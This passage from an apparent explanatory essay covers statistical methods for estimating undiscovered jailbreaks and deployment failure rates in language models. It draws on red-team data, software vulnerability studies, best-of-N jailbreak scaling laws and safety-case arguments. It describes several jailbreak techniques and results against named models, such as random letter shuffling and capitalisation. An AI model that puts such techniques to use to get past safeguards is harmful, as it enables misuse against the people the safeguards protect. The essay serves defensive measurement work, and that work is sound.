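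With only 200 breaks, the estimate is rough. If another 15 types appeared exactly twice, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 22%. The 15% is a share of further breaks, so if the first 200 took 2,000 attempts, about 1.5% of further attempts would produce a new type.

The estimate also doesn't give the number of missing types, since either a few fairly common types or thousands of very rare ones can add up to the same 15%. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough lower limit. It divides the square of the number of types seen once by twice the number seen twice, which here gives 30²/(2 × 15) = 30 missing types.

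### Comparing two teams

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Two red teams can use this method, called capture-recapture, if they attack the same version of a model separately. Suppose team A finds 60 types of failure, team B finds 50, and 20 types appear on both lists. Team B has found a third of team A's types. If it has also found a third of all types, there are 150 in total. Together the teams have found 90 different types, so there would be 60 that neither has found.

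This method works only if a type of failure that one team finds is no more likely than any other to turn up on the other team's list. Real teams tend to find the same easy failures. Suppose a model has 40 easy types, which each team finds with a probability of 90%, and 400 hard ones, which each team finds with a probability of 5%. Each team finds about 56 types, and about 33 appear on both lists. The method gives a total of about 94, so the developer thinks that only 15 are missing when more than 360 are. If the teams work on different subjects, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

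### Software testing as species discovery

A fuzzer tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Statistical Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) reports that practitioners want to know what assurance they get from a fuzzer that finds no bugs, and when they can safely stop it. They can't answer either question by counting failures, because the fuzzer hasn't found any.

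*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats the problem as one of discovering species. Inputs correspond to captured animals, and the program's behaviours, such as the branches of code that an input reaches, correspond to species. If, after a million inputs, three branches have each been reached by only one input, the chance that the next input reaches a new branch is about three in a million. If every undiscovered vulnerability lies in a branch that no input has reached, the chance that the next input hits one is no higher than that. That assumption is strong, because code that inputs have already reached can still fail on an unusual value.

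A red team could make a similar estimate from all its attempts, including the failed ones. If 50 of 5,000 attempts were each the only one of their kind, about 1% of further attempts would be of a kind nobody had tried. A low figure could mean that the team has tried a wide range of attempts, or that its members keep repeating themselves.

### Attack taxonomies

People have to decide which attacks on a language model are of the same type, whereas a program's code determines its branches. *Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, divides jailbreaks into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation (disguising the text of a request). For persuasion, it draws on an earlier study's list of 40 techniques in 13 strategies, which it reduces to six categories. The same persuasive attacks could therefore count as 40 types, 13, six or one.

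The choice of what counts as a type of failure can determine the estimate. If a developer sorts 200 breaks into seven families, each family will probably appear many times, and the Good-Turing estimate will be zero. If each different wording counts as a type, the estimate will be 100%. Both estimates can be right, because the next break will probably use a familiar kind of trick in new words. For retraining, the most useful types are groups of failures that a single fix would remove. A developer could look for these groups by retraining a copy of the model on one break and checking which other breaks stop working, though doing this for every break would take a lot of computation.

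A red team can also use a taxonomy as a checklist of attacks it has yet to try. But one attempt is enough to tick off a category, and a category can contain many failures, as the ring trick in Go did.

A taxonomy can also seem more complete than it is. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, and labelled the 1,364 resulting conversations. They refined their categories after seeing these attacks, so we would expect the categories to fit them well. A stricter test would fix the categories first and count how many later attacks fit none of them. They report that none of the earlier taxonomies they reviewed fully covers the strategies people use in practice, and theirs may have gaps too.

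Even if the finite-stock hypothesis is right and a taxonomy lists every basic technique, attackers can still combine those techniques in new ways. The labels on the Italian conversations record such combinations, and the data are public, so other researchers could count how many appear only once.

### Copied, unreported and repaired breaks

Attackers who copy one another make a search look more complete than it is. Suppose 100 of the 200 breaks are versions of one template that spread among the attackers. If the developer counts them as a single discovery, there are 101 breaks and 31 types seen once, so the Good-Turing estimate rises from 15% to 31%. Copying between two teams also increases the overlap between their lists, which lowers the estimated total. A developer can reduce the problem by counting how many people found each type instead of how many times it was found, and by keeping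 attackers from seeing each other's work.

Missing reports can make the estimate too low or too high. A valuable jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret is never counted. Many companies that pay outsiders to report security holes reward only the first report of each one, so others have little reason to report it again. If a company's records contain no repeats, every type appears once and the estimate is 100%, however thorough the search has been. Developers who use these methods should therefore record duplicates and perhaps pay a little for them.

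Retraining also removes the repeats that capture-recapture depends on. If a developer fixes everything team A finds before team B starts, the two lists will have little or nothing in common, and the method will give an enormous estimate of the number of failures. Both teams need to attack the same version, and the developer should finish collecting a round of failures before fixing any of them. Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites a study in which IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them, a slow practice that would have left plenty of repeats to count.

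Even with perfect records, the estimates cover only failures that current attackers could find with their present methods. Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, describes the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. They had been around for about 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had noticed them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, people soon found many more, which made the technology largely ineffective. No count of earlier discoveries could have predicted this. In another case, a broadcaster encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. A developer can't use the findings of people who were already looking to estimate what such newcomers will find.

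### Do security holes in software run out?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether fixing security holes in ordinary software leaves fewer to find. Rescorla could not rule out a constant discovery rate for individual programs, but the rate declined when he combined 1,391 holes from many programs. At most, the decline implied that people found half of the remaining holes every 2.5 years. The combined data exaggerated it, because newer programs had not existed long enough to have old holes and people may have lost interest in the older programs. His fitted curve implied a total of 1,521 holes, only 130 more than people had already found. If the discovery rate was constant, the total was "effectively infinite". The same records could support either conclusion, depending on how he grouped them.

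In Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, people reported 58 of the original holes in the first half of the study period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall. The researchers tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted the data acceptably. It estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original holes, which would leave about 42.

Such estimates can change as more data arrive. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found that the pool of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD was being depleted, but according to a note later added to the paper, a larger dataset shows the depletion starting later and progressing more slowly. Shi and colleagues, who followed OpenBSD until 2020, found that a tenth of its vulnerabilities went unfixed for more than seven years. The newest releases therefore probably look safer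 than they are, because people have had little time to find their vulnerabilities, and the same applies to newly released language models.

None of these studies could measure how hard people were looking. Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also what he was trying to explain. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore mean fewer vulnerabilities were left or fewer people were working on them.

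OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, became a much more active project after the discovery in 2014 of Heartbleed, a serious vulnerability in the library. By the end of 2016, people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a project may have few known vulnerabilities simply because it makes little effort to find them.

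### How often people find the same hole

Rescorla assumed that every remaining hole was equally likely to be the next one found. When a critic objected that different people often find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that the extent of independent rediscovery was an open question. In 2017, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, tried to measure it using a private collection of zero-days, security holes unknown to the software's maker. CyberScoop reported that other people had discovered about 5.7% of the holes after one year and 40% after 14 years. The holes lasted 6.9 years on average, according to the Black Hat conference slides *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), which include RAND's results.

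This resembles capture-recapture, with the private collection as the first catch and public discoveries as the second. If the collection were a random sample of all holes, the public would be finding about one hole in 18 each year. But its owners may have preferred holes that others were unlikely to find, which would make the public search look less thorough than it was. The Intercept (2017) also reports an objection from Jason Healey of Columbia University that RAND counted a hole as rediscovered only if somebody disclosed it publicly, so the figures leave out discoveries that criminals and foreign governments kept secret.

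A different study that year found much more overlap. According to Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, at least two people or groups independently discovered 15% to 20% of the vulnerabilities within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days. The two results need not conflict, because this study used different data, which included Android and the Chrome browser. Red-team results probably vary in the same way, with many repeats for popular attack styles and few for attacks that require unusual knowledge.

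### One attacker against a large defender

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson explains how a defender can find thousands of bugs and still miss the one that an attacker uses. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year, while Brian, the defender, does the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

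Together, the bugs appear at a rate of one per 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in a year and Brian finds 10,000. Brian's 10,000 are 1% of all the bugs, so there is a 1% chance that they include Paddy's. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but those figures would require 100 million hours.) At this pace, Brian needs about 69 years for an even chance of finding any particular bug. If he fixes everything he finds in the first year, Paddy's next search takes only 1% longer.

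Equally rare bugs are close to the worst case for a defender. If some bugs are much more common, Brian and Paddy both tend to find those first, so Brian's fixes slow Paddy down more. The rediscovery rates in the two 2017 studies were also well above 1% a year. Anderson adds that one fix might remove many bugs. For example, half of the serious ones might be stack overflows, a common memory error that a new compiler could prevent. Retraining that stops a whole style of attack would help in the same way.

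Defenders also have options besides finding every bug. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders must be perfect, because it suggests that anything short of perfection is worthless. He argues that finding and fixing bugs is only part of a security team's job. For example, a developer who detects and bans an attacker early can limit the damage from a jailbreak that the red team missed.

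### Patches and retraining

A software patch usually changes only a few lines. At least 61% of the code in the last OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed in 7.5 years. They could therefore treat the original vulnerabilities as a set that only shrank, and ask how quickly it was shrinking.

Retraining changes the set of failures being counted, because it can also remove or create failures far from the ones it was meant to fix. After each retraining, the developer has to collect failures again and restart the count.

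## From red-team results to the chance of failure in deployment

The chance that a user meets a failure depends on how often people send the inputs that cause failures, so even a complete list of a model's failures would not give that chance. A red team's discovery rate doesn't give it either, because attackers choose difficult inputs and keep rewriting them, so they usually see more failures than other people do. *IH-Challenge* reports that people who attacked the retrained GPT-5-Mini succeeded in nearly 12% of their tasks. But when OpenAI put a safety policy in the model's instructions and ran general safety tests, only 0.7% of its answers were unsafe, down from 6.6% for the original model.

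The probability of failure in deployment can also be higher than the discovery rate. Suppose red-teamers write only in English and succeed in 0.1% of attempts, while 5% of real messages are in a language in which the model fails 10% of the time. At least 0.5% of real messages then cause a failure, which is five times the discovery rate. The discovery rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of failure in deployment.

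### Weighting each break by how common it is

In principle, a developer could convert the discovery rate into a deployment failure probability by giving each break a weight. If each break x has the weight D(x)/A(x), its probability in real use divided by its probability in the attackers' search, then:

D(F) = (sum of D(x)/A(x) over all breaks) / number of attempts

Statisticians call this importance sampling, and the result becomes more accurate as the number of attempts grows. In the earlier role-play example, attackers spent 80% of their attempts on role-play, which made up 1% of real messages, so each role-play break has a weight of 1/80. They spent the other 20% on translation, which made up 0.1% of real messages, so each translation break has a weight of 1/200. In 1,000 attempts, they found 80 role-play breaks and 20 translation breaks. The weights add up to 80/80 + 20/200 = 1.1, and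 dividing by 1,000 gives the correct answer, 0.11%.

Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that any red-teaming method can produce a failure probability in this way if the weights can be computed. This is possible when a program picks words with known probabilities, but nobody knows how likely a particular person was to write a particular message. Grouping messages by attack style, as in the example, avoids the problem only if users' role-play messages cause failures as often as attackers' do. They probably cause failures less often, because attackers refine their prompts. No weight can correct for inputs that the attackers never tried, such as the messages in another language.

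### The rule of three

A random sample of real messages needs no weights. If each message has a chance p of causing a failure, the chance that n independent messages cause no failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if 3,000 messages cause no failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence, by the "rule of three", that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Messages needed, with no failure | Failures a day at that rate, with 1 billion messages a day |
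|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A billion messages a day is a realistic volume, since Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put the use of language models at billions of queries a day. They also calculate that a model with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million failure rate would produce one harmful output a day. That is an average, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have two or more and others none.

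The rule assumes that the messages are independent. If 3,000 messages come from only 300 people, they may provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones. The rule also assumes that the checkers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

A red team that fails 3,000 times in a row can use the same rule, but the 0.1% limit applies to further attempts by those attackers using the same methods, not to the failure rate for users. Retraining also makes the result out of date, so the developer has to test the new version.

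### Two missed injuries

A small number of failures reveals little about the failure rate, as tests of Redwood's injury filter show. Ziegler and colleagues tested their classifiers on 100,033 passages that they had not selected for violence, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of these, and so did the one trained on all three kinds of attack. For each classifier, the 95% interval for the share of injuries missed runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

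Ziegler and colleagues take the equal results as a sign that training on attacks did not affect the filter's performance on ordinary passages. But the results are also consistent with a large change in either direction. If we treat the two counts as independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from 14 times better to 14 times worse. With so few misses, a few wrong labels would matter, although two people labelled each passage and a third settled disagreements.

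A much larger test would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting that retraining had halved the miss rate, the researchers would need about 57,000 passages with injuries for each classifier. Since only 2.4% of ordinary passages contain an injury, people would have to label about 2.3 million passages per classifier. Testing both classifiers on the same passages would reduce the labeling, but even in the best case people would have to label nearly 800,000 passages.

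The rate also depends on the denominator. Readers see only the passages that the filter lets through. The original classifier rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages and let through roughly 73,000 passages in total, including the two with injuries. That is just under 30 injuries per million published passages, with an interval from about 3 to 100. A developer could therefore describe the same filter as missing 0.08% of injuries or as letting through 30 injuries per million passages.

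### Many attempts at the same request

Attackers can repeat a request until it works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000.

This formula always overstates how many requests will succeed after repeated attempts if p is an average over requests of unequal difficulty. Suppose an attacker has 100 harmful requests. Ten of them succeed in 10% of attempts, and the other 90 never succeed. The average is again 1%, so the formula predicts that about 63 requests will have worked after 100 attempts each, when the actual number will almost certainly be ten.

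*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) shows that difficult requests can take many more attempts to jailbreak than easy ones. The attack makes random changes to a harmful request, such as shuffling letters and adding capitals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the 159 unchanged requests harmfully when asked once. The attack worked on 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. If all the requests had been equally difficult, an attack that worked on 41% within 100 attempts would have worked on practically all of them within 1,000.

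Hughes and colleagues found that a simple curve described the results for many models:

−ln(share of requests broken after N attempts) = a × N^(−b)

They fitted a and b to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the share broken after 10,000 attempts with text, or 7,200 with images or audio. The forecasts were wrong by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually worked best, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

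Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the curve has this shape. They analysed the same attacks one request at a time and found that the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k held for each. The average rises more slowly because the easy requests succeed early and leave the very difficult ones. When enough requests have a p close to zero, the average follows a power law like the one above. One model, Llama 3 8B, complied with every request within the allowed attempts. It had no such group of very difficult requests, and its curve rose faster than a power law.

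A developer can therefore forecast better by estimating how p varies between requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts this leads to:

share broken after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

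The exponent α is small when many requests are very difficult. Suppose attackers break 40% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.4, or about 76%. If all requests were equally difficult, it would be 99.4%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the result after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points. They warn that α describes one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so it can change if any of these changes. Their method assumes that attempts are independent, which is reasonable for random changes to a prompt but not for people who learn from each failure.

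Comparisons based on a single attempt can be misleading for the same reason. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. Similarly, a retrained model might resist more single attempts than the old version but comply with more requests after 1,000 attempts. Developers should therefore compare versions at the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

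### Forecasts from the ten worst queries

A test of 1,000 queries may show a trend, though it can't directly show what will happen with a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it triggers the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten highest in a test to those they expect in a larger set.

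Suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^(−8), and the top 0.1% of at least 10^(−6). Looking at ten times as many queries multiplies the exponent by 0.75, from −8 to −6. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase does the same. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have a probability of about 10^(−4.5), and the worst of 100,000 about 10^(−3.4), or 0.04%. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, predicts this pattern for many distributions.

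To test the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these queries to predict the results for larger samples. The table shows the factor by which the forecasts were typically wrong. The comparison method assumes that the logarithms of the probabilities follow a log-normal distribution.

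| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

A forecast that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful, because the true probabilities ranged over many orders of magnitude. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time.

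In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one exact sentence, which can be calculated directly, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword, and the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5. This is encouraging, but a few hundred samples per query can't measure very small probabilities, so the test probably covered an easier range of probabilities.

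The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones and that attackers don't adapt. The largest set of later queries was also at most 1,000 times the size of the test set. If the queries come from a red team, the method predicts what would happen if similar attackers made many more attempts, not how often the model would fail in ordinary use. A developer who retrains on the ten worst queries needs new queries for the next forecast.

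### Estimating a failure rate without waiting for failures

Finding a failure can take thousands of samples even for one fixed query. Angell and colleagues asked five small models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but 74% produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. The 74% is uncertain because a language model judged the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if the model never gave a harmful one.

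Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. They could compute these weights because a language model assigns an exact probability to every answer. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, harmless rewording of a question sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when users word the question differently.

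Wu and Hilton studied even rarer outputs in very small language models with one to four layers. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and found the true values by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the output, much as a red team does, and corrects for the search.
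- Activation extrapolation examines the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often it would go far enough to cause the output. One version splits the activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion combinations.

On the four-layer model, the best importance sampling method was typically wrong by a factor of about 5, compared with about 14 for always guessing the same value. Extrapolation did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the known probabilities of other outputs, which a developer would not have. The inputs were random sequences of words or characters, and each "failure" was a single token (a word or part of a word), whereas real failures often take a whole conversation.

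Extrapolation is still interesting because it can estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a random-looking code. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. If similar methods worked for language models, a developer could estimate the rate of a failure that no attacker had found, and train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, by contrast, lowering the estimate amounts to attacking the model and retraining it as usual.

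Newer methods try to produce the estimates with less computation or make the models easier to forecast. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts computing time toward unfinished answers that look likely to become failures, without building an unsafe version of the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that a fixed forecasting method predicts its highest risk scores more accurately. The training makes a correction only if it would also lower the model's risk score on that task, so the model does not become predictable by failing more often.

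### Four claims about reliability

A developer who says that a model is "robust" or "safe" could mean any of these:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What fast repair does |
|---|---|---|
| No known break still works | Repeated tests of every recorded break | Makes the claim true again after each report |
| The next break costs at least a stated amount | Timed searches by attackers with stated skills and tools | Makes attackers search again |
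| Ordinary use fails less often than a stated rate | A large random sample of real use | Lowers the rate if the repaired failures were common |
| No catastrophic failure will ever happen | Proof, or far more failure-free use than is practical | Comes too late for the first failure |

Even a claim that retraining fixed known breaks needs repeated trials. When Hughes and colleagues repeated a successful prompt, it worked again only about 20% of the time. A developer who tried such a prompt once on the new version would see it fail about 80% of the time even if retraining had changed nothing. With an unchanged model, the chance of seeing only failures drops below 5% after 14 tries. *IH-Challenge* makes this kind of claim when it reports that retraining "saturates an internal static agentic prompt injection evaluation". The attacks in a static evaluation are fixed in advance, so the result doesn't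 cover attackers who adapt.

A claim about how much effort an attack takes has to specify the attackers, as AISI did when it reported that an expert needed more than seven hours to jailbreak one system. A total search time, such as OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours on GPT-5.6, is not enough.

For ordinary use, developers usually report failure rates on test sets, such as the 0.7% for GPT-5-Mini. These rates are useful for comparing versions on the same test. To make a claim about deployment, the developer would also have to show that the test resembles real use, or sample real use directly. Someone who reviews 10,000 random messages a day for a month and finds no failures could rule out a rate above one in 100,000, provided the model doesn't change during that month.

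The strongest claim is what Ziegler and colleagues call "high-stakes reliability", avoiding even one catastrophic failure during deployment. For a 95% chance of getting through a year without one, the expected number of failures in that year must be at most about 0.05. By the rule of three, supporting this with 95% confidence would take 3/0.05 = 60 years of failure-free use at the same volume. This figure is the same for any volume, because more messages provide more evidence but also more chances to fail. Since very low rates are hard to measure, Ziegler and colleagues suggest measuring the failure rate on deliberately difficult inputs and the effort needed to find a new input that makes the model fail. Both measures improved in their own results, but they acknowledge that training "did not eliminate failures completely".

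### Repair after release

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) argues that a developer can keep the risk low, even if the model has jailbreaks, by continuing to test the safeguards after release and responding before an attacker can do serious harm. A repair that takes a month is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days. But a novice might need months of help from the model, which gives the developer time to act.

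The speed of repair can matter more than the number of jailbreaks. Suppose a new universal jailbreak becomes public every 60 days on average, at random times, and each works until the developer repairs it. If repairs take 30 days, at least one public jailbreak works on 1 − e^(−30/60), or 39%, of days. If repairs take one day, this falls to 1.7%. An attacker who depends on public jailbreaks and needs 90 days of access in total would need about eight months in the first case and 15 years in the second. New jailbreaks appear at the same rate in both cases, so faster repair can greatly delay an attacker even if failure migration does not slow down.

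This calculation assumes that the developer learns of each jailbreak as soon as attackers do. A jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret stays unpatched until someone else finds it or monitoring detects its use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* simulates novices who begin misuse attempts at different times, and counts how many more succeed once a universal jailbreak becomes available. With its example settings, the risk per unit of time levels off after the model has been in use for many months. These settings are illustrative, so the simulation shows how to make the argument but doesn't estimate the actual risk. If a new attack defeats the safeguards and the developer can't repair them, the safety case relies on the developer restricting access to the model quickly enough.

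Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts for monitoring as well. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among recent messages and estimate how much longer the model can run before a failure becomes likely. This would also reveal some changes in how people use the model, which a forecast made before release would miss.

Later fixes don't protect a model that people have already downloaded, because an attacker can keep using the old version. A safety claim about such a model therefore has to hold against every attack that anyone will find later.
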